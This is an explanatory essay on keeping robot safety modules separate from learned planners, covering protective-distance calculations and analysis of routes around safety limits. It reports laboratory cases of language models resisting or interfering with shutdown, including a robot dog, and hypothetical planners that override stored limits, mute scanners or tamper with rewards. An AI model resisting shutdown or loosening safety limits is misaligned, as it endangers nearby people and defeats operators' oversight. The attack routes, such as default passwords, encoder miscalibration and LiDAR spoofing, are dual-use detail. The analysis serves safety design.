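# Keeping a safety perception module separate from the autonomous device it supervises

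## What is a safety perception module, and what limits does it enforce?

A safety perception module is a set of sensors and software that a robot or driverless vehicle uses solely for safety, to detect people and obstacles. It compares what it detects with fixed limits, such as a minimum distance or a maximum speed, and slows or stops the device if it breaks one. The device also has a planner, often a learned model, that chooses its movements to complete a task. Safety engineers try to keep the module separate from the planner in both software and hardware, reasoning that a device cannot loosen limits it cannot access. The question is whether separation does stop a device from weakening its own limits, and which ways of weakening them remain.

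### A warehouse vehicle

A hypothetical example is a low, flat vehicle that carries goods through a warehouse at up to 2 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog. The MiR250, made by the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), is a similar vehicle with the same top speed, according to its specification sheet (MiR, 2023).

Someone sends the vehicle to a point on its map. Cameras and laser scanners measure the surroundings, and the planner works out a route. As the vehicle drives, the planner keeps adjusting the route to avoid obstacles that aren't on the map, such as a pallet or a person. This process produces a speed for each drive wheel, which the motor controller turns into current. The planner normally handles people well, by going around them or waiting.

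The safety path starts at a laser scanner near the floor. SICK's *microScan3 Pro I/O, microScan3 Pro I/O − EFI-pro* (2023), the operating manual for one such scanner, suggests a beam height of about 150 mm, which is low enough to detect someone lying down as well as a standing person's legs. The scanner monitors a protective field, an area around the vehicle in which nothing unexpected may appear. In its user guide for the shelf-carrying MiR250, MiR (2023) explains that when an obstacle wider than about 70 mm enters the field, a safety controller, a small computer separate from the navigation computer, stops the vehicle. It can open switches that cut power to the motors, and spring-loaded brakes engage. It also informs the navigation computer that the vehicle has stopped. This path from the module to the motors is the override, and it keeps the vehicle stopped even if the planner continues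 to command 2 m/s.

The scanners often serve both paths, so the two are less distinct at the sensor end than at the motor end.

### Safety functions and stored limits

A safety function consists of a triggering event, a reaction, and a rule for restarting. MiR's *Safety functions overview* lists eleven of them for the MiR250. In personnel detection, an object in the protective field triggers a stop, and the vehicle resumes automatically once the field has been clear for two seconds. The overspeed function stops the vehicle if it exceeds its speed limit, and someone must press a button before it can move again.

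Each function also has a failure rate. For personnel detection, it is 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or roughly one in 155 years of continuous running. This rating applies only to a particular set of limits, and MiR warns in the user guide that it no longer applies once anyone modifies the scanner configuration.

The stored limits form a table of values. When the MiR250 drives forward without a shelf, its field reaches 350 mm ahead at up to 0.3 m/s and grows in steps to 2,625 mm at speeds of 1.70 to 2.07 m/s. Sensors on the motors measure the speed used to select the field, so the selection does not depend on the planner's speed reports. The forward speed limit is 2.07 m/s without a shelf and 1.3 m/s with one. When the vehicle slowly approaches a charging station, the fields switch off and a speed limit of 0.3 m/s applies instead.

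A limit can also slow a device before stopping it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot arms with a warning field around the protective field. The arm runs at its normal speed while the warning field is clear. As a person comes closer, the permitted speed falls linearly, reaching zero at the edge of the protective field. Other curves are possible, but a linear one is practical because a safety assessor can follow it during acceptance tests.

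### How long the protective distance must be

The protective distance has to cover everything the vehicle does between the moment a person enters the field and the moment it stands still. For a while it does nothing at all: the scanner has to register the person, the signal has to travel, the brakes have to bite. During this reaction time *t* the vehicle keeps its speed *v* and covers *v* × *t*. Then it brakes. With a constant deceleration *a* it needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, and so covers *v*²/(2*a*). A margin *m* allows for measurement error and the like. The whole is:

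*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *m*

The example vehicle travels at 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s, a deceleration of 2 m/s² and a margin of 0.4 m. It rolls 0.6 m before the brakes act and another 1.0 m while braking. Adding the margin gives a protective distance of 2.0 m for a person standing still. At 1 m/s the same vehicle would need only 0.95 m, because braking distance shrinks with the square of the speed.

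The MiR250, a real vehicle, follows this formula closely. MiR tested it at six speeds and measured stopping distances from 135 mm at 0.3 m/s to 2,410 mm at 2.07 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and a deceleration of about 1.2 m/s², the formula gives all six distances to within about 3 cm. The MiR250 therefore brakes more gently than the vehicle in the example, so its longest field is longer than 2.0 m.

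Its margin is 215 mm at every speed, which is probably the sum of the 65 mm scanner tolerance MiR states and the flat 150 mm SICK prescribes for vehicles with little ground clearance. SICK includes the 150 mm because the scanner detects the leg, and the foot sticks out in front of it. SICK adds 350 mm if there is a strong reflector nearby, and a further allowance for brakes that weaken with age. The 0.4 m in the example is a round figure for such allowances.

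All of these numbers apply only under the conditions used to produce them. MiR tested a new robot on a laboratory floor of known friction, and it requires a brake test at each site before the vehicle operates there.

### What happens when the limit shrinks

Suppose someone or something changes the stored distance from 2.0 m to 1.0 m, and the vehicle comes down the aisle at 2 m/s toward a person who is standing still. The override begins only when the gap is 1.0 m. The vehicle travels 0.6 m of that during the reaction time. Braking over the remaining 0.4 m reduces the square of its speed from 4 to 4 − 2 × 2 × 0.4 = 2.4, so it hits the person at about 1.55 m/s, more than three quarters of its original speed.

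| Gap at which the stop begins | Outcome for a person standing still |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | Vehicle stops 0.4 m away |
| 1.6 m | Vehicle stops just as it touches the person |
| 1.4 m | Contact at 0.9 m/s |
| 1.2 m | Contact at 1.3 m/s |
| 1.0 m | Contact at 1.55 m/s |
| 0.6 m | Contact at 2.0 m/s, before the brakes act |

Cutting the limit by up to 0.4 m does no visible harm because the margin absorbs it. Beyond that, the harm increases quickly. A vehicle with a limit of 1.6 m would pass a casual demonstration but have no margin left.

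The left-hand column gives the gap at which the stop actually begins. This limit in effect can differ from the stored limit because it also depends on detection. In *Advanced vision and the future of robot safety in manufacturing*, Vu (2020) gives the example of dark fabric, which reflects so little infrared light that a sensor may fail to register the legs of someone in dark jeans. If the scanner on the example vehicle first registered such a person at 1.4 m, the limit in effect would be 1.4 m and the contact speed 0.9 m/s, even though the stored limit would still be 2.0 m. Vu was chief technology officer of Veo Robotics, which sold a camera-based safety system, and she describes the remedy used in that system, which is to assume a person is in any space that the sensors cannot confirm is empty.

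A person walking toward the vehicle needs more room than one standing still. The extra distance is the walking speed multiplied by the vehicle's total stopping time, including reaction time, because the person keeps walking until the vehicle stops. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses this calculation for robot arms and assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German statutory accident insurance, takes the same speed from the current international standard on the placement of safety sensors. The example vehicle needs 1.3 s to stop, which adds about 2.1 m and roughly doubles the protective distance.

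For vehicles, however, SICK's calculation leaves this term out, assuming that the person recognises the danger and stands still. If the person instead walks steadily toward the example vehicle, the vehicle is still moving at about 1.45 m/s when they collide, even with the limit unchanged at 2.0 m. That is almost as bad as halving the limit for someone who stands still.

### Why the module usually stops the device

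A safety function has to bring the device into a safe state, in which it no longer endangers anyone. For most machines, that state is standstill. Vu describes a mode of operation in which a robot counts as hazardous when it is moving and safe when it is stationary. Standstill also needs nothing to maintain it, since a vehicle with its motors off and its spring brakes on stays where it is even if every computer on board has failed.

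*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots with learned components, describes the stop categories in the standard for machine controls. A category 0 stop removes power at once. A category 1 stop slows the machine in a controlled way and then removes power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. The MiR250 makes a category 1 stop when a person is in its field and a category 0 stop when it exceeds its speed limit.

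Cutting the power is not a safe way to stop a walking humanoid, because the robot falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 m. A light curtain on the open side of the cell detects a person, and a certified safety controller sends a stop signal by radio. This part is conventional, but the robot must then reach a balanced standstill, which only its own balancing software can achieve. If the signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 s, and the worst case for the whole sequence was about 1.1 s, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 m/s to cover nearly 1.8 m.

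Ding and colleagues also cut the radio link in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced halt every time. Twelve trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, by the formula that Gao and colleagues give for such tests. The balancing software has no failure rating, whereas the pair of power switches that does this job in a conventional Siemens system is rated at about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours.

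Stopping can also be dangerous for a car on a motorway, because a car standing in a fast lane is an obstacle to the traffic behind it. The hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop, but getting there takes steering, and steering requires a working view of the road for some time after the fault. A module that can only brake cannot get the car there. It either needs more abilities of its own, which make it harder to check, or has to rely on the planner it supervises.

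### Who has the authority to intervene

Planners avoid people too, and some do it well. Developers can train a planner with penalties for collisions or excessive force, and a common method limits the expected total of these penalties over a run. Gao and colleagues point out that a limit on the average guarantees nothing about any single run. A planner can stay within the limit and still occasionally hit someone, if it does well enough the rest of the time. The module has no task to complete, so it stops the vehicle whenever an object is in the field, however urgent the delivery.

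A safety module differs from a planner, however well the planner avoids obstacles, because it has what Gao and colleagues call intervention authority, the power to change, reject or replace an action. In their arrangement, the learned model proposes an action and an independent mechanism decides whether it may go ahead. Engineers use the term runtime assurance when a simple, checkable component supervises a complex one in this way. Ding and colleagues were strict about what counted as a safety function. Their humanoid also had a laser-based obstacle stop running on its own computer, which did much the same thing as a safety function, but they left it out of the safety case because nobody had established how reliable it was or how independent it was of the rest of the robot.

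On the warehouse vehicle, the module has this authority. The planner can drive more slowly than the limits allow but never faster, and after an overspeed stop it cannot set off again until a person presses the button. On the humanoid, the module has less authority because it can only request a stop, which the robot's own software must carry out.

The module's authority over the motors is only as useful as the limits that trigger it. The people who make and commission the vehicle are responsible for setting those limits, and they have legal duties when they do so. If the planner could overwrite the stored 2.0 m limit with 1.0 m, the module could still stop the vehicle, but it would act 1.0 m too late.

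## In what ways could a device lower its own safety limits?

The most direct way for a vehicle to loosen a safety limit is to overwrite the stored value, for example by changing 2.0 m to 1.0 m. The vehicle can lose the same 1.0 m with the stored value still at 2.0 m if the scanner uses a smaller field, the stop signal arrives late, or a rack hides the person until the last moment. Each of these reduces the effective limit, and the vehicle hits the person as hard as it would if the stored value had been changed.

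A device can lower its own safety limits because of a fault, meaning a broken part or an honest mistake. Training can also reinforce a habit of lowering a limit because doing so led to faster deliveries, even if nothing in the planner represents that limit. An attacker can interfere from outside. Finally, the planner might lower a limit deliberately, having worked out that this would help it finish the task. The right defence depends on the cause. For example, a second sensor exposes a broken one but does little against an attacker who alters both.

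### Writing a new value

The stored limits are settings in the scanner and the safety controller, and anyone who can log in to those devices can change them. Until June 2020, MiR shipped its robots with default passwords on the safety controller. MiR warns in its security advisory *PSA-007* (2021) that an attacker on the robot's internal network could use these passwords to disable the emergency stop. The advisory gives the weakness a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2020-10276*, adds that an attacker could load a manipulated program onto the controller and alter the scanner configuration. The robot would still navigate normally, so the change would be hard to detect before an incident.

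Both documents are about attackers, but a default password works for any software on the same network. The navigation computer is presumably on that network, since it exchanges data with the safety controller. A planner that outputs only a speed for each wheel cannot log in to anything, but a language model that can run commands on the robot's computer might be able to. Either planner is unlikely to learn a habit of logging in, because training can only reinforce actions that the planner already tries from time to time.

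A device could also weaken its protection without changing the stored protective distance, by raising the number of scans in a row that must detect an object before the scanner responds. This setting is meant to prevent stops for insects or welding sparks. *Operating instructions S3000 Safety Laser scanner* (SICK, 2025) recommends four scans for vehicles and allows up to sixteen. If each scan takes 30 ms, going from four to sixteen adds 0.36 s to the reaction time, and the example vehicle travels another 0.72 m before it brakes. With the stored distance still at 2.0 m, it would hit a standing person at about 1.1 m/s.

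### Software updates and continued learning

A legitimate update can also loosen a limit. MiR's *General safety precautions* tells operators to transport only pallets that match the scanner configuration file in use, so a valid file can be wrong for a particular load. A valid file could also be wrong for a particular vehicle. A lighter model that brakes twice as hard as the example vehicle needs a field of only 1.5 m. If an update installed that model's file on the example vehicle, the vehicle would hit a standing person at about 0.6 m/s.

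Continued learning is harder to check, because there may be no single number to compare before and after. Suppose the module recognises people with a learned model, and its maker retrains the model on records from the warehouse. If staff have marked every stop without an injury as a false alarm, the retrained model will need stronger evidence before it detects a person. It might then detect someone at 1.4 m instead of 2.0 m, in which case the device would hit them at 0.9 m/s.

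A device could lower its own safety limits without anyone intending it. Its planner could contribute by causing many harmless stops, which then fill the training records. To do this deliberately, the planner would need more, such as the ability to choose which records it uploads. An attacker could also tamper with the update or the records.

### Smaller fields and the speed that selects them

Like the MiR250, the example vehicle uses shorter fields at lower speeds, because with a 2.0 m field it could never approach a shelf. An example from SICK has one field for standstill and three for driving forward at speeds up to 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 m/s. Each field has to be long enough for the highest speed in its range, so the example vehicle would need forward fields of about 0.6, 0.95 and 2.0 m.

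Detection fields often depend on more than speed. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* describes fields that bend in the direction of a turn and are larger when the robot carries a payload. ABB, another maker of warehouse vehicles, also takes the load into account.

Switching to a smaller field does not by itself reduce safety, because a slower vehicle needs less room. A planner that slows down to get through a narrow gap is behaving as intended. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (2023) describes older guided vehicles as relying on the safety system to brake for obstacles, whereas the planners of newer mobile robots try to keep the fields clear. These newer planners already adapt their driving to the limits. The dangerous case is a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s with the 0.95 m field, because it would hit a standing person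 at 1.6 m/s.

If the planner supplied the device's speed to the scanner, a single wrong number would be enough to lower the safety limits. SICK's S3000 scanner can instead get the speed from encoders, sensors that emit a pulse each time a wheel turns through a small angle. In SICK's worked example, 91 pulses correspond to one centimetre of travel. SICK calls for two encoders with separately laid cables, so that the scanner can detect a fault in one of them.

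The scanner uses the higher of the two speeds, so one encoder reading too low cannot shrink the field. The installer can allow the readings to differ by up to 45%, since wheels turn at different rates in a bend. If the difference is larger, the scanner shuts the vehicle down, but not immediately. At speeds of 0.3 m/s or more, it tolerates the mismatch for up to 20 s, and the example vehicle could travel 40 m in that time, protected only by the encoder that still works. A speed outside all the configured ranges, by contrast, triggers a stop.

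Two encoders do not help against an error they share. If someone entered 182 pulses per centimetre for both instead of 91, the two readings would still agree, but both would be 1 m/s when the vehicle was doing 2 m/s. The scanner would then select the 0.95 m field.

Some vehicles have a safety controller between the encoders and the scanner. In SICK's *Drive Monitor FX3-MOC* (2014), the controller checks the speed and then selects the scanner's field. SICK requires any control that switches fields to meet the safety level of the application, which an ordinary navigation computer normally does not. MiR rates field switching on the MiR250 at 4.01 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 285 years of continuous running. That figure covers failures of the parts but not the risk from an attacker or a planner with access to them.

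### Muting

Muting means temporarily suspending the field, as the MiR250 does when it docks at a charging station. If the example vehicle muted its scanner in an open aisle and nothing else changed, it would hit a person at the full 2 m/s.

On the MiR250, the substitute limit of 0.3 m/s guards against this, and MiR's speed monitor cuts the power if either drive wheel exceeds it. A vehicle at that speed has about 2% of the kinetic energy it has at 2 m/s, but it can still injure someone. MiR tells operators to mark docking areas as hazard zones and keep people out of them.

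Muting also needs a safe trigger. ABB's *SF_MutingPar* documents a program block for safety controllers that combines sensor signals with an enabling command from the control system. Paired sensors must respond within a set time of each other, at most 4 s. A timer limits how long the whole sequence can last, but it can be set as high as 120 minutes, so a careless setting could leave the field off for far longer than a vehicle needs to dock.

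In ABB's *Optical Safety devices*, the controller also checks that the muting sensors switch on and off in every cycle, which exposes a sensor that someone has deliberately held in one position. As another check, SICK lets the installer specify the allowed order of monitoring modes, so a sudden jump from normal driving to docking would break the sequence.

These checks work less well if the planner can legitimately request muting. If a person is standing in front of the vehicle near a charging station, the vehicle has to wait while the field is active. A planner trained to deliver quickly may learn to request docking mode and creep past the person at 0.3 m/s. A planner that understood the rules could also do this on purpose.

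### False positions and objects

A module may rely on the planner for more than speed. If docking mode depends on the vehicle's map position, and the navigation computer supplies it, an error of a few metres could mute the scanner in the middle of an aisle. MiR warns operators not to rely on the forbidden zones in its maps for safety, partly because localisation errors can take a robot into them. A safety limit based on the same map would have the same problem.

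A device could also lower its safety limits by mislabelling objects. The MiR250's scanner does not distinguish people from pallets, so a false label has no effect on it. A more selective module might apply a safety distance of 2.0 m to people and 1.0 m to goods, which would let the vehicle work close to shelves. If the module took its labels from the planner, a person labelled as a pallet would get only 1.0 m, and the vehicle would hit them at 1.55 m/s. A planner trained to avoid unnecessary stops might learn to favour the goods label in doubtful cases.

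False information can also enter at the sensor. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), researchers tampered with the laser scanner data of a tactical autonomous vehicle running its normal production software. The false data looked plausible, and the vehicle behaved unsafely even though an unaltered camera was observing the same scene. The researchers did not examine the software's internal algorithms, but its behaviour was consistent with heavy reliance on the laser scanner to detect nearby obstacles. The test concerned only the driving software, but a safety module using the same scanner would also receive the false data, which would be a common cause failure.

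Defending against false objects can loosen a safety limit. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tests safeguards that leave the perception software unchanged. One of them makes the controller wait until an obstacle has persisted for a short time before it brakes hard. This filters out brief phantom obstacles, but it also delays hard braking when the obstacle is a real person.

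### Blocking or delaying the override

A module can detect a person at the right distance and still fail to stop the vehicle if its message is lost or delayed. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that control physical machines, treats this problem as separate from corrupted sensor data and compromised controllers. At 2 m/s, the example vehicle travels another 0.2 m for every tenth of a second of delay. A delay of 0.2 s uses up the whole margin, and one of 0.5 s has the same effect as halving the stored limit.

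Good wiring makes the override hard to block by accident. The MiR250 has an input for an external emergency stop that triggers when the voltage falls to zero. A broken cable therefore stops the robot, and anyone trying to block the signal has to keep the voltage up. The switches that cut power to the motors can also weld shut. SICK's scanner can check after each stop whether they opened, and it prevents a restart if they did not.

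Delay is more likely when the override passes through software that the planner also uses. The humanoid tested at Siemens relied on its own balancing software to come to a standstill. If a planner shared a processor with such software, it could accidentally slow the stop by using too much computing time. An attacker might also hide the interference. *From bits to atoms* describes CORMAND2, an attack that changes what a robot physically does while the monitoring data appears normal. A stop test is therefore better evidence that the override works than a status message reporting that it is ready.

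### Moving or loading the device

The planner can change what the module can detect without having access to it, because the planner controls where the vehicle goes. If it saves time by cutting close to the end of a rack, which the scanner cannot see through, a person may come into view only 1.2 m ahead, and the vehicle will hit them at 1.3 m/s. Height also affects detection. MiR warns that its robots cannot reliably detect obstacles above or below the scanner's plane, or glass walls. If a humanoid's safety cameras are in its head, looking down at a box could take a nearby person out of view.

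Loading affects the stopping distance. MiR states that the MiR250 stops within its field only if factors including the payload, its centre of mass and the floor friction are within specification. Suppose an excessive load reduces the example vehicle's deceleration from 2 to 1.2 m/s². The module would begin the stop at the correct distance of 2.0 m, but the vehicle would still hit the person at 0.8 m/s.

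Hard acceleration has a similar effect, because the formula for the protective distance assumes constant speed during the reaction time. Suppose a vehicle is just reaching 1 m/s when a person is at the edge of its 0.95 m field. If it keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² for the 0.3 s before the brakes act, it reaches 1.6 m/s and covers 0.39 m. It then needs 0.64 m to stop but has only 0.56 m, so it hits the person at almost 0.6 m/s. SICK warns about this for vehicles that start very quickly from standstill, and requires a larger field for them.

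A device would most plausibly lower its own safety limits through learned habits. Cutting corners and accelerating hard both save time, so ordinary training could reinforce them even if the planner has no representation of a limit.

### The routes compared

The contact speeds below are for the example vehicle travelling at 2 m/s toward a person standing still. The last four columns show what is possible, not how often it happens.

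| Route | Example | Contact speed | Fault | Learned habit | Attacker | Deliberate plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stored value | Distance changed from 2.0 to 1.0 m | 1.55 m/s | Yes | Unlikely | Yes | With write access |
| Update or continued learning | Person first detected at 1.4 m | 0.9 m/s | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the planner can influence the update or the training data |
| Laxer mode | Scanner muted, with no substitute speed limit | 2.0 m/s | Yes | If the planner can request modes | Yes | If the planner can request modes |
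| False report | Speed reported as 1 m/s | 1.6 m/s | Yes | If the module uses the planner's data | Yes | If the module uses the planner's data |
| Blocked or delayed override | Stop begins 0.5 s late | 1.55 m/s | Yes | If they share a processor or signal path | Yes | If they share a processor or signal path |
| Movement or loading | Person appears from behind a rack at 1.2 m | 1.3 m/s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without access to the module |

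### Has a device loosened its own limits?

There appears to be no documented case of a deployed device loosening its own certified limits. The closest example is the default passwords on MiR's robots, but MiR disclosed these as a weakness, and its advisory does not mention anyone exploiting them.

The lack of cases is only modestly reassuring. A loosened limit does no harm until someone is in the way, and even then the margin can hide a small change. An investigator might also blame poor visibility for a collision at the end of a rack, without asking whether the planner had learned to cut the corner. A planner that can only command wheel speeds could not have rewritten a limit directly, so its clean record is weak evidence about planners with broader access.

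Laboratory evidence on language models is more direct, though it concerns shutdown rather than protective distances. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction not to. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributed this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro to unclear instructions, since the model complied in all 1,000 runs once it was told that shutdown took priority. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reported that a language model controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

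None of these experiments tested a certified safety controller, and the models Schlatter and colleagues name, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. The experiments do show that a model may interfere with a stop mechanism it can reach. Even if unclear instructions explain this behavior, the concern remains for a warehouse, because a planner that has misunderstood its priorities can change a limit from 2.0 m to 1.0 m just as effectively as one pursuing its own plan.

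## Why should separation stop a device from changing its limits?

Engineers can rarely rule out every cause of a loosened limit by studying the planner, so the case for separation concentrates on what the planner can reach. It has five premises:

1. A laxer limit would often improve the planner's score.
2. A planner that gains from a laxer limit, and is able to change the limit, may end up changing it.
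3. If nothing the planner does can affect the stored limit, the limit is the same whatever planner the device runs.
4. Separating the module from the planner removes every route from the planner's actions to the stored limit.
5. If the stored limit stays the same, so does the distance at which the device stops.

If all five premises hold, a device with a separate module cannot loosen its own limits. Premise 3 is close to a mathematical truth. Whether premise 4 holds depends on how well the makers built each device, and premise 5 is false in general.

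### What a planner gains from a laxer limit

Suppose the developers of the example vehicle score its planner on deliveries per hour. The vehicle loses 4 minutes an hour to safety stops with the 2.0 m limit, but would lose only 1 minute with a 1.0 m limit. Its working time would rise from 56 to 59 minutes an hour, or about 5%. If each delivery takes 4 minutes, the vehicle would make 14.75 deliveries an hour instead of 14.

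The developers could subtract points for collisions. With a penalty equal to 1,000 deliveries per collision, the laxer limit still raises the score if it causes fewer than one extra collision in about 1,300 hours of driving. Raising the penalty to 100,000 deliveries would move that threshold to about 130,000 hours. The planner would then have to balance a small, steady gain against an event that may never have occurred in training.

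These figures are invented, and the gain varies. A planner that already stays far from people triggers few stops, so the gain is small. In a crowded warehouse, the gain could be much larger than 5%.

### Would a planner change its own constraints?

A planner that would gain from a laxer limit might still leave the limit alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analysed ideal agents that can rewrite their own goals at any time. They found that the outcome depends on how the agent judges the future:

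- An agent that judges the future by whatever goals it will have by then does best to adopt a goal that gives full marks for everything.
- An agent that ignores the effects of rewriting itself is indifferent, so it may do it by accident.
- An agent that foresees the effects, and judges them by its present goals, makes only changes that leave it acting just as well by those goals.

The 2016 paper's example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug through which it can set its own score to the maximum. The foresighted agent doesn't use the bug, because its future self would then stop trying to win. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof of this kind for agents that rewrite themselves only when they strictly gain by it. The 2016 proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

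This result does not show that a warehouse device would leave its stored limit alone. A foresighted planner would keep its goal of making deliveries, but the limit is not part of that goal. Lowering the limit raises deliveries from 14 to 14.75 an hour, so the planner's reason for keeping its goal is also a reason to lower the limit. Everitt and colleagues point out a similar gap in the chess example, where their proof does not cover an agent that keeps its goal but alters the chessboard program to report wins.

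The developers could make the distance part of the goal, for instance by deducting points for every second the vehicle spends moving within 2.0 m of a person. A foresighted planner would preserve that deduction, even against changes by its developers. If worn brakes later made 2.5 m necessary, the planner would score the change as a loss under the old goal. The 2016 paper gives resistance to modification as the main risk with agents of this type.

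All of this applies to perfect optimisers that know what their actions will do, and a trained planner is far from that. If it has access to the limit, it may be closest to the indifferent agent, which has no particular incentive to change the limit but might do so anyway. Premise 2 is therefore only that the planner *may* change the limit, which is enough reason to look for a safeguard that doesn't depend on the planner's incentives.

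### Without a path there is no influence

Premise 3 has an exact form. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw decision problems as diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the second. For the example vehicle, let *D* be the planner's decisions, *L* the stored limit and *U* the planner's score. A policy *π* is a complete rule for choosing decisions, so every possible planner corresponds to some policy. If no chain of arrows leads from *D* to *L*, then for every policy:

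P(*L* = 2.0 m | *π*) = P(*L* = 2.0 m)

The probability that the stored limit *L* is 2.0 m does not depend on the planner *D*. The value of *L* follows from its own causes, such as the number an engineer entered and any fault in the memory chip. None of those causes depends on *D*, so replacing one planner with another does not change *L*. The memory chip can still fail, but it fails equally often whichever planner is used.

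The equation covers every policy, so it holds however capable the planner is and however badly its training went. Results about incentives are weaker. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path runs from its decision through that variable to its score. Here that path is *D* → *L* → *U*, and developers could remove the incentive by breaking either link.

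To cut the second half, the designers would have to stop a laxer limit from improving the score. They could penalize the planner for the time it would have lost in each encounter with a person at a 2.0 m limit, whatever the stored limit is. The 2021 paper has a comparable fix for a system that recommends posts: reward predicted clicks instead of real ones, so that manipulating the user no longer increases the system's reward. This removes the incentive to change the limit, but a planner with a bug could still overwrite it by mistake. Separation cuts the first half, *D* → *L*, so it guards against accidental changes as well as deliberate ones.

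### Is the path really absent?

An equation based on a causal diagram doesn't protect anyone if the diagram is wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships and works less well when they change over time. In a warehouse, these relationships may be unknown or may change.

A diagram of MiR's robots as designed would presumably have had no arrow from the navigation software to the scanner configuration, but the default passwords on the safety controller created a path between them. A path can also exist for only an hour a month, while a technician's laptop connects the two networks.

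A device can also change its limits by influencing people. If its planner causes many harmless stops, an annoyed human supervisor may ask for a smaller protective field. The planner never touches the stored value, and no software barrier prevents this, but the limit then depends on how the planner drives.

A humanoid robot has more ways to change its limits than a vehicle does because it has hands. The 2016 paper's examples of self-modification include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code. A robot with that ability could in principle open a cabinet and connect a cable to the safety controller. Engineers can list and check the possible ways for a planner that commands only two wheel speeds. The list for a humanoid with hands and network access is much longer, and they can't be as sure that it is complete.

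*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) stresses that an arrow in a causal diagram shows only that one variable can depend on another. A path in the diagram therefore doesn't prove tampering, and a vehicle without separation may never change its limits.

### The stop distance can change anyway

Premise 5 fails because the planner's actions change the world, and the module reacts to the world. Let *s* be the distance at which the module first detects a person. Leaving delays aside, the limit in effect is:

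*E* = min(*L*, *s*)

In an open aisle, *E* equals the stored 2.0 m. When the vehicle cuts the corner of a rack, as in the earlier example, *E* falls to 1.2 m. The path is *D* → vehicle position → *s* → *E*, and it continues to the score because cutting the corner saves time. So even with perfect separation, the planner can reduce the limit in effect and has an incentive to do so.

The formula also means that *E* can never exceed *L*, so the stored limit is the most protection a person can get. Separation prevents the planner from reducing that limit, but it does not guarantee a minimum level of protection. To guarantee one, the module would have to respond to areas it cannot see, for example by slowing the vehicle wherever a rack hides part of the aisle, in line with Vu's remedy of treating unconfirmed space as occupied.

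Everitt and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that scores it. The agent can change the scoring rule itself or the information that the rule receives. They illustrate the first kind with a small grid world in which the agent should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. Floor tiles store the reward for each object, and stepping on a tile flips its value. A standard learning agent does best by making both objects earn points and then collecting everything. If the designers put those tiles out of reach, the agent could no longer change the rule, but it might still be able to give the rule misleading information. The paper proposes different solutions for the two problems.

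The stored limit is like the scoring rule, and what the scanner detects is like the information. The comparison is imperfect because a safety limit isn't a reward, but it suggests that a device needs a second defence for what the scanner detects.

### The reference monitor

A version of premise 4 came up in computer security more than fifty years ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Guards and locked doors could not stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run any program. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do.

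The checker has to meet three requirements, which carry over to a safety module fairly directly:

| Requirement | For a shared computer | For the example vehicle | How the vehicle could fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamperproof | No program can alter the checker | The planner cannot write to the scanner or safety controller | Both accept a default password |
| Always in use | Every access goes through the checker | The override applies to every motor command | The planner can switch the scanner off by requesting docking mode |
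| Small enough to verify | Analysis and tests can cover it completely | The module compares measured distances with a stored field | The module contains a large learned model |

Anderson adds that if the checker is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to verify. By the same rule, a planner that can mute the vehicle's scanner is part of the safety system. Its developers would have to verify the whole planner or remove its ability to mute the scanner.

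A Honeywell computer of the time shows how a design can fail. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write files, the program called on the operating system, which mostly ran with that check suspended. The operating system was not a reliable checker either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and attackers had repeatedly broken into it. An obstacle stop inside a robot's navigation software has the same weakness, because verifying the stop means verifying the software around it.

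Size matters because testing alone cannot show that a system is secure. Teams of expert attackers had succeeded against every system they were known to have tried, and Anderson warned that even a failed attack would leave a system's security unknown. The same problem affects learned planners today. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), formally verifying robot policies built end to end on large models is infeasible with current tools. The paper also notes that many safety constraints need only a few sensor values, such as laser distances and the robot's position. Its design therefore splits the robot's software so that one part turns the camera image and the instruction into a short summary, and a separate part combines that summary with the sensor values to choose the action. A scanner with a stored field is simpler still, since it needs neither the image nor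 the instruction.

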